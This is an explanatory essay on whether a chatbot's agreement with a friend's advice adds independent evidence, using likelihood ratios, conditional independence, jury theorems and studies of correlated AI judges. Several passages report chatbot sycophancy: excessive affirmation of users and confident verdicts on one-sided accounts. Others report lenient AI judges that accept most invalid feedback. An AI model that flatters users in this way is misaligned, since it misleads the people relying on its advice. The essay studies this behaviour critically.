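# When an AI advisor fails to be an independent second opinion

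## The question and the ideas it needs

A second opinion is a further judgment that people seek to check an answer someone has already given. On personal matters, they have mostly gone to friends and relatives for both opinions. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, many have also begun to ask chatbots, which are programs that reply to typed messages in ordinary prose. Often the friend and the chatbot give the same answer, and the person who asked is then more confident than either answer alone would have made them. Whether the agreement is good enough evidence to justify that added confidence depends on why the two answers match.

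Suppose Ruth has worked for nine years in the accounts department of a hospital. A friend from university is starting a company and has offered her a job with lower pay and some shares. Ruth has more or less decided to take it. Over dinner she describes the plan to Helen, her closest friend, who tells her to go for it. That night Ruth types the same account into a chatbot, which writes a paragraph about savings and health insurance and then also advises her to take the job. Ruth now feels sure, because two very different advisors agree.

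Ruth talked about how stale the hospital job has become and how good the product is, but she left out that the company has money for only eight months and that the founder's last business ended in a quarrel with a partner. Neither Helen nor the chatbot could have known this, and Ruth's wording made clear which answer she hoped for.

Ruth may still be right to leave. The question is how much more confident the second "go for it" should make her.

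### How many people ask AI for personal advice

In February 2026, 10% of US adults said they use chatbots for emotional support or advice, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). The figure comes from a survey of 5,119 people by Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*. They also found that only about half of adults use chatbots at all, so the share among users is closer to one in five.

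A different survey found a similar number three months later. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) reports that 27% of internet-using US adults had recently used AI for some social or emotional purpose. That category is broad enough to include entertainment, but 38% of the people in it had asked for personal advice, which is again about 10% of internet-using adults. Like Ruth, 39% of the group had at some point used AI to explore a question about their career or education.

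Companies can also count conversations rather than people. For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, ran an automatic classifier over roughly 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026. In about 38,000 of them, or 6%, people wanted to know what they themselves should do in their personal lives. Of these, 26% concerned work and careers, just behind health and wellness at 27%.

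The same researchers found that 22% of people mentioned having sought support elsewhere, from family, friends, professionals or digital sources. This is the closest thing to a count of people in Ruth's position, but it is rough because it includes people who had seen a doctor or searched the web and leaves out anyone who had asked a friend and saw no reason to mention it.

The share of conversations that seek life advice may be higher for ChatGPT. *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a figure of about 15%, from an internal document at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The article relays a New York Times story, and the Times got the document from an employee. *Se il chatbot diventa il nostro personal guru* (2026), from the Italian news channel Sky TG24, gives the same figure, but it isn't independent confirmation because both articles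 rely on the same document.

### The argument

The worry about Ruth can be set out as four premises:

1. Friends soften their advice.
2. Chatbots soften theirs too.
3. The friend and the chatbot therefore tend to agree for reasons other than the truth.
4. People count the agreement as if it came from separate judges.

The conclusion is that people who consult both end up overconfident.

The first two premises are about softening in the sense of leniency, an advisor's tendency to approve even when approval is not deserved. Helen is lenient if she would say "go for it" to Ruth's face about a plan she would call reckless if it were a stranger's. Kind wording alone does not weaken the evidence, because Helen could say very gently that she would wait a year and Ruth would still know what Helen thinks.

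Premises 1, 2 and 4 are empirical. Testing the first requires comparing what people tell their friends with what they privately think, or with what they tell strangers. Testing the second requires comparing chatbots' replies with some standard of deserved approval. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They use the term social sycophancy for an AI model's excessive affirmation of a user's actions, views or self-image. Premise 4 is a psychological claim about what Ruth does with the two answers, and in particular whether she regards the chatbot as neutral because it has no friendship to protect.

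Premise 3 is a matter of probability. If we know how often each advisor approves good plans and bad ones, and how much the same things influence both advisors, we can calculate how often they will agree on a bad plan. A survey can't overturn that calculation, but its inputs have to be measured.

The premises don't all matter in the same way. If the first is false and Helen is blunt with everybody, her "go for it" is good evidence by itself, and Ruth's confidence may be about right even if the chatbot adds almost nothing. If the fourth is false and Ruth dismisses the chatbot's reply as typical of chatbots, she comes to no harm even if the other three are true. Most criticism of AI advice targets the second premise, but a flattering chatbot misleads only the people who take its flattery at face value.

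Leniency is only one reason why two advisors might agree whatever the truth. Ruth also told Helen and the chatbot the same one-sided story, which would sway even two severe advisors. Her story is a common cause, meaning something other than the truth that pushes both advisors toward the same answer. Leaving this out makes the argument look weaker than it is, because the third premise could hold even if the first two were false.

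The two problems often occur together. Anthropic counts it as sycophancy when Claude gives an overconfident verdict on an incomplete or one-sided account. One of its examples, much like Ruth's case, is a reply that quitting a job tomorrow without a plan "sounds like the right call". A more careful advisor would have asked what was missing from the account.

### How developers train a chatbot

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that contains billions of adjustable numbers. Developers set those numbers in two broad stages. In the first, they have the model predict each next word (or piece of a word) in an enormous quantity of human writing, from books to web forums. After each prediction, an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to make the word that actually came next more probable. The resulting model can plausibly continue almost any text, including a letter from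 someone who wants advice about a job. In the second stage, the model produces several answers to the same request, and people rate which are better. Usually a separate model learns to predict these ratings, and the developers adjust the chatbot until its answers score well. AI now does part of the rating as well. In one late step that Anthropic describes, Claude produces two replies to an invented relationship problem, and another copy of Claude grades them against the company's written principles.

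This matters for a question like Ruth's because raters can't check the advice as they could check arithmetic. They see a reply about whether to leave a hospital for a start-up and judge how good it looks, but they don't find out whether the person took the advice or was glad of it two years later. Their ratings therefore reflect which advice people like to read much more than which advice turns out to be right. How much leniency this produces in practice has to be measured, and it may vary between models.

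### What a second opinion is for

A second opinion is useful because the first may be mistaken, but it can expose a mistake only if it could have differed from the first. Suppose Helen is wrong about the start-up because she doesn't know its money runs out in eight months. Someone who has seen the company's books might catch the error, but someone who has heard only what Helen heard cannot, however clever they are.

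They might still catch other errors. Helen may have forgotten about health insurance, and the chatbot's reply brought it up. An advisor supplies reasons and questions as well as a verdict, and a good list of questions for the founder would be useful even if the verdict were worthless. The four-premise argument is about the verdicts, so it isn't a reason for Ruth to ignore the rest of the reply.

The argument doesn't apply to some people. Anthropic found users who said they had turned to AI because they could not reach or afford a professional. If they have asked nobody else, the chatbot's answer is their first opinion, and they have no agreement to overcount.

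People also go to advisors for things other than a check. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, asked 228 people to describe a personal situation they wanted advice on. Each then rated how important various kinds of support would be, either from someone close to them or from an AI system. Those asked about a close person put much more weight on emotional support (understanding and care), by 0.77 standard deviations, and on esteem support (validation and recognition of one's strengths), by 0.64. They also put somewhat more weight on gaining certainty, by 0.29. The two groups did not differ significantly in how they rated practical advice and new perspectives.

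These are ratings of what people would want, and people may behave differently when they face a real decision. But the ratings suggest how Ruth could go wrong without anybody deceiving her. Part of what she wants from Helen is support, and Helen's "go for it" may mean little more than "I'm on your side". That is a good thing for a friend to say, but it becomes a problem when Ruth takes it as Helen's estimate of the company's prospects and then treats the chatbot's reply as a check on that estimate.

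### Likelihood ratios

To say how much a "go for it" is worth, one needs a measure of evidence. The standard one is the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable a piece of advice is if the claim is true than if it is false. Take the claim to be that Ruth's plan is a good one, in the sense that two years from now she would be glad she went. Then, for Helen's advice,

likelihood ratio = (chance that Helen says "go for it" if the plan is good) ÷ (chance that she says it if the plan is bad).

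Suppose friends bring Helen 200 plans of this kind, 100 good and 100 bad. She says "go for it" to 90 of the good ones and, out of kindness, to 60 of the bad ones. Her likelihood ratio is 90 ÷ 60, or 1.5. Of the 150 plans she approves, 90 are good, which is 60%. So if Ruth thought her plan had a 50% chance of being good, Helen's approval should raise that to 60%.

In general, Ruth takes the odds she gave the plan before she asked and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio. Odds of 1 to 1 become 1.5 to 1, which is the same 60%. If she had started at 3 to 1 in favour (75%), she would end at 4.5 to 1, or about 82%. The ratio measures what Helen's advice contributes, separately from Ruth's starting odds.

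Helen's leniency is reflected in the 60 bad plans she approved. If she had approved only 15 of them, her ratio would be 6, and her "go for it" would raise Ruth's confidence in the plan from 50% to about 86%. If she had approved 90, the ratio would be 1 and Ruth would learn nothing from her "go for it", however warmly Helen meant it. With the original numbers, a "don't" from Helen would be quite informative. It should lower Ruth's confidence from 50% to 20%, because Helen says it to 10 good plans and 40 bad ones.

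The chatbot's reply also has a likelihood ratio, but the rule allows Ruth to multiply by it as well only if Helen's and the chatbot's opinions are independent. Roughly, this means that if you already knew the true answer, learning one opinion wouldn't help you predict the other. Ruth can't assume this, because Helen and the chatbot both got their facts from her.

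## What it means for two opinions to be independent

The condition for multiplying Helen's likelihood ratio by the chatbot's can be stated exactly. Sort all the plans that people might bring to the two of them into good ones and bad ones. Among the good plans, Helen's answer must be no help in predicting the chatbot's, and the same must hold among the bad plans. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, states the condition in this two-part form for any pair of believers. In symbols, with a bar that means "given that":

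P(chatbot approves | Helen approves, plan is good) = P(chatbot approves | plan is good)

P(chatbot approves | Helen approves, plan is bad) = P(chatbot approves | plan is bad)

The usual name for this is conditional independence, because it holds on the condition that the truth is fixed.

In the example of the 200 plans, Helen approves 90 of the 100 good ones and 60 of the 100 bad ones. Suppose the chatbot approves 80 of the good ones and 50 of the bad ones. If it is independent of Helen, it approves 80% of the good plans whether or not she approved them, which means 72 of her 90 and 8 of the other 10. It also approves half of the bad plans either way, which means 30 of the 60 she approved and 20 of the 40 she turned down.

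Independence has to be judged separately for good plans and bad ones. When the two are lumped together, the chatbot approves 102 of the 150 plans that Helen approves (68%) but only 28 of the 50 that she rejects (56%). Her answer then helps predict the chatbot's, but only because both of them approve good plans more often than bad ones. Goldman (2001) notes in *Experts* that any two sources that are even slightly reliable will be correlated in this way. In Barnett's example, two people who are each right five times in six must agree at least two-thirds of the time, even if they have nothing else in common.

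Independence also doesn't make an advisor useful. A chatbot that told everybody "go for it" would satisfy both equations, since Helen's answer could never change the prediction, but Ruth would learn nothing from the chatbot's advice.

### Separate, different or disagreeing advisors

Conditional independence is hard to observe, and people may rely on signs that are easier to see. Ruth might consider Helen and the chatbot independent because they have never spoken. Barnett uses a deliberately unrealistic example to show why this isn't enough. Dawn tells the sex of chickens from their head movements, while millions of other people go by the way a chicken struts. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies either. Dawn judges a particular chicken female, and the millions judge it male. A bystander who knows all this should think the two answers about equally likely. The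 millions may never have met, but they count as one opinion because knowing what one of them thinks is enough to know what they all think.

Helen and the chatbot have never talked to each other either, but both judged the start-up from what Ruth told them. Contact between advisors can even be harmless. In *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, Dellsén distinguishes direct influence, where an expert adopts a view because a colleague holds it, from indirect influence, where the expert weighs evidence or arguments the colleague supplies. If Helen told another friend that the founder seemed evasive, and that friend then looked up the founder's last company, Helen would have influenced the friend's opinion, but it could still expose her mistake.

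Having one human advisor and one machine helps Ruth only if that difference leads them to make mistakes about different plans. A mercury thermometer and a digital one work on different principles, but both will read too high if they hang on a sunny wall. Similarly, Helen and the chatbot may arrive at their answers differently, but neither had heard about the eight months. Two accountants with the same training would be a better pair of advisors for Ruth if one of them had seen the company's books.

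An advisor who sometimes disagrees with Helen may still not be independent of her. Barnett imagines two students, Beth and Chad, taking a logic exam. Chad rolls a die before each question. If he rolls a six, he writes the opposite of Beth's answer, and otherwise he copies her. He disagrees with her on about one question in six, and if she is right more often than not, so is he. But once you have seen Beth's answer, Chad's gives you no further evidence about which answer is correct, because it depends only on hers and the die.

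Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so Ruth could send the same account twice and get two different verdicts. If the chatbot disagrees with Helen only by chance, its disagreements are no more informative than Chad's sixes. Its agreement is useful only if it contradicts her approval more often when the plan is bad than when it is good.

### How a friend and a chatbot become dependent

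In a case like Ruth's there are at least five ways for the two opinions to become dependent:

1. Ruth gives Helen and the chatbot the same one-sided account.
2. Helen and the chatbot follow the same norm of kindness.
3. Ruth tells the chatbot what Helen said.
4. Helen consulted a chatbot before she answered.
5. The chatbot learned from text that people like Helen wrote.

The one-sided account is a common cause of both opinions, and how one-sided it is varies from plan to plan. A flattering description of a bad plan makes both Helen and the chatbot more likely to approve than a fair one would. So even among bad plans, Helen's approval suggests that the description was flattering, which makes the chatbot's approval more likely.

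Kindness doesn't always make two opinions dependent. Suppose Helen and the chatbot each approve a fixed share of bad plans out of kindness, with chance deciding which. Each "yes" is then weaker evidence, but the two are still independent, because knowing that Helen was kind about a plan doesn't help predict whether the chatbot will be. They become dependent when they tend to be kind about the same plans, for instance if both soften whenever the asker sounds eager or has had a hard year. This is probably the usual pattern, because tact largely means noticing how much someone wants to hear a yes.

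If Ruth types "my best friend thinks I should do it", she gives the chatbot a reason to agree that has nothing to do with the company. Dellsén describes how a doctor may handle the same difficulty. When asked for a second opinion, the doctor can set aside the first diagnosis and report only what the symptoms and test results suggest. A chatbot has this habit only if its training instilled it, but Ruth could avoid the problem by leaving the sentence out.

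Influence can also run from the chatbot to Helen. If Ruth had first described the job in a text message, Helen might have pasted it into a chatbot before dinner. Ruth would then have heard much the same advice twice, once from the chatbot and once from Helen. Using another company's chatbot would have helped Helen only to the extent that the two companies' models differ.

The effect of training is harder to judge. The chatbot may have picked up people's habit of cheering on their friends, along with their blind spots about start-ups. But it has also learned from many people whom Ruth will never ask. Barnett describes someone who surveys three reliable friends and adopts the majority view. This person's opinion is informative to someone who has heard from only one of the friends, though not to someone who already knows what all three think. If the chatbot works like a rough survey of what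 people would advise, it could add a good deal to Helen's opinion, provided that she doesn't share most people's mistakes about such plans.

### Whether a follower can add evidence

Philosophers have argued most about the case in which one advisor follows another. Goldman asks how a layperson should choose between experts who disagree, and in particular whether to side with the larger group. He describes a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Their agreement gives an outsider no more reason to trust the guru, however many followers there are. Similarly, hearing a rumour from four people gives no extra reason to believe it if they all accepted it uncritically.

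Goldman's proof uses the likelihood ratio. For Helen and the chatbot it comes to this:

combined ratio = Helen's ratio × [P(chatbot approves | Helen approves, plan is good) ÷ P(chatbot approves | Helen approves, plan is bad)]

The part in square brackets is what the chatbot adds. If the chatbot always followed Helen, both probabilities would be 1, and dividing one by the other would leave her ratio unchanged. A follower who only sometimes agrees with Helen can also leave it unchanged. Suppose a mutual friend, Nadia, repeats Helen's approval eight times in ten, whether the plan is good or bad. Helen and Nadia then both approve 72 good plans and 48 bad ones, and 72 ÷ 48 is 1.5, the same as Helen's ratio alone. Goldman calls someone like Nadia a non-discriminating reflector.

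A second believer's agreement adds evidence only if the second is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Goldman calls this partial conditional independence and describes two ways to achieve it. The second believer may reach the belief without relying on the first, as when two people witness the same accident from different corners. Or the second may listen to the first's reasons, think of objections that the first never considered, and agree only after finding answers to them.

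Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, argues that Goldman's principle about followers isn't true in general and that the formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain the objection with Coady's example of a weather forecaster. People who repeat her forecasts may be good at judging meteorologists even if they are poor meteorologists themselves. When sensible people who know her record believe that tomorrow will be cold, a newcomer has more reason to believe it than her forecast alone would give. On this view, Goldman wrongly treats the newcomer's probabilities as fixed, when the followers' trust ought to change them.

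Suppose a town has two forecasters who each make 100 forecasts. One gets 90 right. The other guesses and gets 50 right. A newcomer who hears a forecast without knowing whose it is should give it a 70% chance of being correct. A neighbour knows nothing about weather but knows the forecasters, and repeats only the good one's forecasts. If the neighbour repeats the forecast the newcomer heard, its chance of being correct rises to 90%.

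So followers can add evidence, as Coady holds, but the neighbour also meets Goldman's condition. The neighbour repeats 90 of the 140 correct forecasts and only 10 of the 60 incorrect ones. For the newcomer, who can't tell the forecasters apart, the neighbour's agreement is therefore a much better sign of a correct forecast than of an incorrect one. Goldman's condition still holds, but Coady has identified a kind of person Goldman's examples overlook, someone who can't tell true claims from false ones but can tell good sources from bad.

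Jennifer Lackey also rejects the demand for independence. Christensen and Lackey (2013), in their *Introduction* to a volume of essays on disagreement, describe her chapter as arguing against the common assumption that several equally well-placed people who disagree with you count for more than one only if their beliefs are independent of one another. Barnett explains her reasoning with the exam. Chad's agreement with Beth counts for something if he copies her after checking her work or deciding that she is good at logic. It counts for nothing if he copies her blindly, but Lackey thinks his irrationality is enough to explain that, since he would have copied a fool just as readily, and so she sees no need for a separate rule about dependence.

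In Barnett's chicken example, everyone who goes by the strut is rational and 90% reliable, yet a million of their opinions are no better evidence than one, so irrationality can't be the whole explanation of why agreement sometimes adds nothing. Barnett proposes asking how predictable the agreement was beforehand. If you could have been certain that Chad would end up with Beth's answer, his answer adds nothing to hers. Suppose instead that Beth gets 10 questions out of 12 right and that Chad, when he checks her answers, catches one of her two mistakes. They then agree on 11 questions and are right about 10 of them, or 91%, compared with 83% for Beth alone. If Chad checks every answer but never changes one, they agree on all 12 and the figure stays at 83%, however conscientious he looks.

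If Chad has vetted Beth's record and found it good, his assessment of her is a reason to trust her answer. It would be just as good a reason if he had missed the exam.

Together, Goldman, Coady and Lackey allow for a follower who checks the claim and for one who checks the source. If Ruth tells a chatbot what Helen advised, it would struggle to check the source, because it has no information on whether Helen has ever been right about a start-up. It could check Helen's reasons if Ruth passed them on. Helen is better able to check a chatbot's answer, since she can compare it with what she has learned about Ruth over the years, though on a busy evening she may just read it out.

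A welcome claim raises a further difficulty. Coady extends the defence of followers to rumours, arguing that people tend to pass on what they find plausible, so a rumour that has travelled far has survived many people's judgment. He makes an exception for rumours that spread because they meet some psychological or social need. Alexandra (2014), in *What to Believe Now*, a review of Coady's book of the same name, replies that such needs also affect what people find plausible. Alexandra grants that workplace rumours tend to be accurate, because colleagues have a stake in the truth and some of them have inside information. There is less reason to trust encouragement for a friend. If everyone in Helen's circle repeats that Ruth should go ahead with her plan, they may have assessed the plan, or they may just like the idea of Ruth leaving the accounts department.

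### Common causes and Condorcet's jury theorem

Two people who hear the same story can go wrong together even if neither follows the other, and none of this covers that case. *Independent Opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013) analyses this kind of dependence using the example of jurors who think better of a defendant when the sun is shining. Even if you already know that the defendant is innocent, one juror saying "innocent" is evidence that the day is sunny, which makes it more likely that the next juror will say the same. The jurors' opinions are independent only if you hold fixed both the weather and the defendant's guilt or innocence.

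Dietrich and Spiekermann generalise this with a principle from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. Roughly, if two things don't affect each other, they are independent once you hold fixed everything that affects both. They therefore define independence relative to the whole decision problem, meaning the truth and all the common causes of people's opinions. Helen and the chatbot might well be independent in this sense, given both the merits of the job and Ruth's account. But Ruth would have to know how misleading her account was before she could multiply their likelihood ratios.

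Ruth's question also differs from a trial in that the truth lies in the future. Whether she will be glad in two years can't have caused anyone's opinion now. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe jurors who learn that a defendant bought cyanide. The purchase makes poisoning easier and also makes the jurors suspicious, so it influences both the truth and their opinions. Similarly, the company's bank balance will help determine whether Ruth is glad she went, and it would have affected the advice if anyone had mentioned it. An advisor on a question like hers responds to the truth by responding to facts of this kind.

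Common causes greatly affect how much a crowd of advisors is worth. The classic result on crowds is Condorcet's jury theorem, which he published in 1785 and Laplace first proved formally in 1812, as Dietrich and Spiekermann (2011) recount in *Epistemic Democracy with defensible premises*. It concerns a question with two possible answers, one of them correct, and voters who are each right with the same probability, which is above one half whichever answer is correct. If the voters are independent given the truth, adding more of them, while keeping the number odd to avoid ties, makes the majority more likely to be right, and the probability approaches certainty. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of 3 is right about 65% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%.

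Now suppose the voters all rely on the same evidence. On 70% of questions, the easy ones, the evidence points the right way and each voter has a 75% chance of being right. On the other 30%, the hard ones, it misleads and each has only a 25% chance. A single voter is still right 60% of the time overall, but a majority of 101 is now right only about 70% of the time, because it gets almost all the easy questions right and almost all the hard ones wrong. In their revised theorem, Dietrich and Spiekermann prove that under assumptions like these, the majority's accuracy approaches the share of easy questions as the group grows but can't exceed it. One of their examples is a team of doctors deciding whether a woman is pregnant after a rare false negative on her test. Adding doctors who rely on the same test result would make the team more likely to be wrong.

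Ruth made her question hard to answer by leaving out the eight months. If the plan is bad, she could describe the job in the same words to a hundred more friends and chatbots, and most of them would very probably still tell her to go.

### How much independence is enough

Ruth has less justification than most people for treating her advisors as independent until she has a reason not to, because they take their views from her. The philosopher John Pollock suggested a default of this kind to Goldman, who rejected it because people who work in the same field so often take their views from the same third party.

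But Ruth doesn't need full independence. For the chatbot's "go for it" to add anything to Helen's, it need only meet Goldman's weaker condition: among the plans that Helen approves, the chatbot must be more likely to approve the good ones than the bad ones. Suppose it approves everything Helen does except six bad plans, which it turns down because nobody has said who will pay the salary in a year's time. The two advisors are then heavily dependent, but they both approve 90 good plans and 54 bad ones. Their agreement raises Ruth's confidence that the plan is good from 60% to 62.5%, a small gain but more than Nadia could give her.

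The condition can hold in one direction and fail in the other. If Chad copies Beth's answer and sometimes makes mistakes in copying, his answer adds nothing to hers, but hers adds something to his. Similarly, Barnett says it can be worth seeing an original document when you already have the photocopy. Helen and the chatbot can each add to the other's opinion only if each responds to some fact relevant to the plan that the other misses or ignores.

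Helen and the chatbot may well draw on different information. Helen remembers how Ruth coped the last time money was short. The chatbot can draw on what thousands of people have written about joining small companies, and it brought up health insurance when Helen didn't. But these differences matter only if they could have changed the answer. If the chatbot would have written "go for it" whatever health cover Ruth turned out to have, its paragraph on insurance gives her no extra reason to trust the verdict.

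## How much two agreeing opinions are worth

A simplified version of Ruth's case shows how much she can lose when two advisors overlap. Suppose her plan is either good or bad, and before asking anyone she thinks it has a 50% chance of being good. A candid advisor, one who says what they really think, approves 80% of good plans and 20% of bad ones. These rates are invented, and some of the results below would change with different ones.

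### Two candid advisors

One candid approval has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4, so it turns Ruth's even odds into 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

If two candid advisors are independent once the truth is fixed, their ratios multiply:

- Both approve a good plan: 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64
- Both approve a bad plan: 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04
- Likelihood ratio: 0.64 ÷ 0.04 = 16

Odds of 16 to 1 are a probability of 16/17, or about 94%. Ruth would be right to feel this sure if Helen and the chatbot were both candid and nothing but the truth influenced both of their opinions.

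### Adding the pressure to be kind

Now suppose that in half of all cases, whether the plan is good or bad, an advisor feels such pressure to be kind that they approve whatever they think. In the other half the advisor is candid. The approval rates become:

- Good plans: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9
- Bad plans: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6

These are Helen's rates from the example of the 200 plans, so one approval again has a ratio of 1.5 and makes Ruth 60% confident.

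What a second approval adds depends on whether both advisors feel the pressure in the same cases. If it strikes each of them separately, they are lenient but still independent:

- Both approve a good plan: 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81
- Both approve a bad plan: 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36
- Likelihood ratio: 0.81 ÷ 0.36 = 2.25, or 69%

But if the pressure comes from Ruth's own eagerness, Helen and the chatbot feel it in the same cases. In that half they both approve everything, and in the other half they are candid and independent, with the 0.64 and 0.04 from before:

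- Both approve a good plan: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.82
- Both approve a bad plan: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.52
- Likelihood ratio: 0.82 ÷ 0.52 ≈ 1.58, or 61%

The chatbot's agreement has moved Ruth only from 60% to 61%. Under shared pressure, the chatbot rejects 8 of the 90 good plans that Helen approves and 8 of the 60 bad ones, so the proportion of good plans hardly changes. Of the 52 bad plans that both approve, 50 get through because neither advisor was willing to say no.

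### Ignoring leniency and ignoring the shared cause

Ruth could make two mistakes here. If she takes both approvals as candid, she will be 94% confident, when only 69% would be justified even if each advisor were lenient independently of the other. If she allows for their leniency but forgets that the same pressure acts on both, she will be 69% confident when she should be 61% confident. With these numbers, ignoring leniency is the much larger mistake.

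This affects what Ruth should look for in a second advisor. Another lenient advisor, whose moments of leniency were unrelated to Helen's, would bring Ruth's confidence to 69%. A candid one would bring it to 86%, because the ratios of 1.5 and 4 multiply to 6. The candid advisor is also independent of Helen in this example, since only a pressure that the candid advisor ignores could have linked them.

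But leniency is not always the larger mistake. It depends on how common the pressure is:

| Share of cases with pressure | One approval | Two approvals, separate pressure | Two approvals, shared pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 94% | 94% |
| 10% | 75% | 90% | 83% |
| 20% | 70% | 84% | 75% |
| 50% | 60% | 69% | 61% |
| 80% | 53% | 57% | 53% |

When pressure is rare, at 10%, Ruth loses about 5 points by ignoring leniency and about 6 by ignoring the shared cause. The two losses are roughly equal at 20%, and above that she loses more by ignoring leniency.

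A different common cause could also reverse the order. Suppose nobody is lenient, but both advisors depend so heavily on Ruth's account that they always give the same answer. Their two approvals are then worth only one, so the figure is 80% instead of 94%, and the whole drop comes from what they share.

In general, two approvals are worth less when the advisors share the pressure than when each faces it separately, as long as candid advisors approve good plans more often than bad ones and the pressure strikes some cases but not all. With shared pressure, two approvals can even be worth less than one. Suppose candid advisors never approve a bad plan, and pressure again strikes half the time. Helen alone then approves 90 good plans and 50 bad ones, so her approval makes Ruth 64% confident. Helen and the chatbot both approve 82 good plans and the same 50 bad ones, so their joint approval makes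 Ruth only 62% confident. The second approval lowers her confidence slightly because it makes it more likely that both advisors were under pressure, and an approval given under pressure is no evidence that the plan is good.

### Why a "no" is worth more than a "yes"

In this example, an advisor under pressure never says no, so every "no" comes from the candid half. The ratio for a "no" is (0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8), or 1/4. The 0.5 cancels, so the ratio is the same as it would be if the advisor were always candid. Helen's "no" therefore moves Ruth much further (from 50% to 20%) than her "yes" does. More pressure would make a "no" less common without making it weaker evidence.

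For the same reason, Ruth could have learned more if the chatbot had disagreed with Helen. After Helen's approval, Ruth is at 60%. If the pressure is shared, a second approval takes her to 61%, but a refusal takes her back to 50%. The refusal shows that there was no pressure this time, so Helen's approval must have been candid, and two conflicting candid opinions cancel out. If the pressure is separate, Helen may just have been kind even though the chatbot refused, so Ruth should fall to 27%. Two refusals have a ratio of 1/16 and bring her down to 6%, whether the pressure is shared or separate.

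The political scientist Randall Calvert made a related argument in a 1985 model of political advice. As *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) describes it, an unexpected recommendation from a biased advisor can warn a leader about a bad policy in a way that a neutral advisor's can't. A friend who encourages everybody gives this kind of warning when they say "please don't."

Stockbrokers, who also tend to say yes, show the asymmetry. The University of Michigan's *Stock buy recommendations from brokers who seldom give such advice fare better* describes an analysis of 438,000 recommendations from 463 investment banks and brokerage firms. "Buy" advice from the brokers who gave it least did better, by half a percentage point a month, than "buy" advice from those who gave it most. Downgrades to "hold" or "sell" did better when they came from the brokers who gave the most "buy" advice,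 by almost as much.

AI models that check other models' work can also be lenient. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models judge AI-written feedback on 366 faulty programs by school students. Human experts had marked some of the feedback as valid or invalid. Most of the models accepted more than 96% of the valid items but rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. At exactly those rates, an acceptance has a ratio of 0.96 ÷ 0.75, or 1.28, and a rejection has a ratio of 0.04 ÷ 0.25, or about 1/6.

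Majority voting did not solve this, as a majority of the 14 models caught only 19% of the invalid feedback. When Jain and colleagues threw out anything that at least four models had rejected, they caught 31% and still kept more than 95% of the valid items. They needed human labels to choose the threshold of four, and most of the invalid feedback still went undetected. But the improvement is what one would expect if a lenient judge's rejection deserves more weight than its acceptance.

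However, a rare "no" is informative only if it reflects some judgment about the thing in question. In *Unanimously Bullish*, Zhang (2026) recorded daily calls by the AI models Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US stocks between February and November 2026. Fewer than 2% of Claude's calls were "sell", but the models' "sell" calls were not informative on their own. When Zhang tested a policy of following DeepSeek's "sell" calls, the resulting sales were statistically indistinguishable from random sales on the same dates.

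The pressure must also be equally common with good and bad plans. Suppose it is present in 70% of bad cases and 30% of good ones, perhaps because people plead hardest for the plans they have doubts about. Helen then refuses 14% of good plans and 24% of bad ones, and her "no" lowers Ruth's confidence only to 37%. Her refusal is still evidence against the plan, but it is weaker evidence because it also shows that she felt free to refuse, which is more common when the plan is good.

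### The effective number of opinions

Ruth could also have asked several people for a numerical estimate of how likely the company was to survive for two years. She could then have averaged their answers, and there is a standard formula for how much correlated estimates are worth.

Suppose each estimate misses the truth by an error that is zero on average. The errors all have the same variance (average squared size), σ², and the errors of any two advisors have the same correlation, r. The average of n estimates then has an error variance of

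σ² × [1 + (n − 1)r] ÷ n

With m independent advisors it would be σ² ÷ m. Setting these equal and solving for m gives the number of independent advisors who would do as well:

m = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)r]

Clemen and Winkler (1985) give this result in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. As n grows, m approaches 1/r but never exceeds it.

| Correlation of errors (r) | Two advisors count as | Ten advisors count as | Ceiling (1/r) |
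|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | none |
| 0.2 | 1.67 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.11 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Clemen and Winkler called such limits "remarkably low". Even with a correlation of only 0.5, Ruth could ask any number of people and still have no more than the equivalent of two independent opinions.

Human experts' forecasts often correlate more strongly than this. Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* cites an average correlation of 0.60 among 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* who forecast the magazine's advertising pages, about 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. But these are correlations between the forecasts themselves, and forecasts also correlate when everyone is tracking the truth, so putting these figures straight into the formula would probably make the experts look more redundant than they are.

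Researchers who test AI models as judges can avoid this problem, because they know the right answers and can measure directly how the judges' errors correlate. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had ten AI judges, built from five models with two prompt styles each, pick the better of two responses. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges. For three leading models from different companies, the correlation was 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.41 independent judges.

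In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine judges on a language task and found a correlation of 0.39 between them. At that correlation, the nine were worth only 2.18 independent judges, and adding more would not raise the figure above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, compared with 99.99% for nine independent judges of the same average accuracy.

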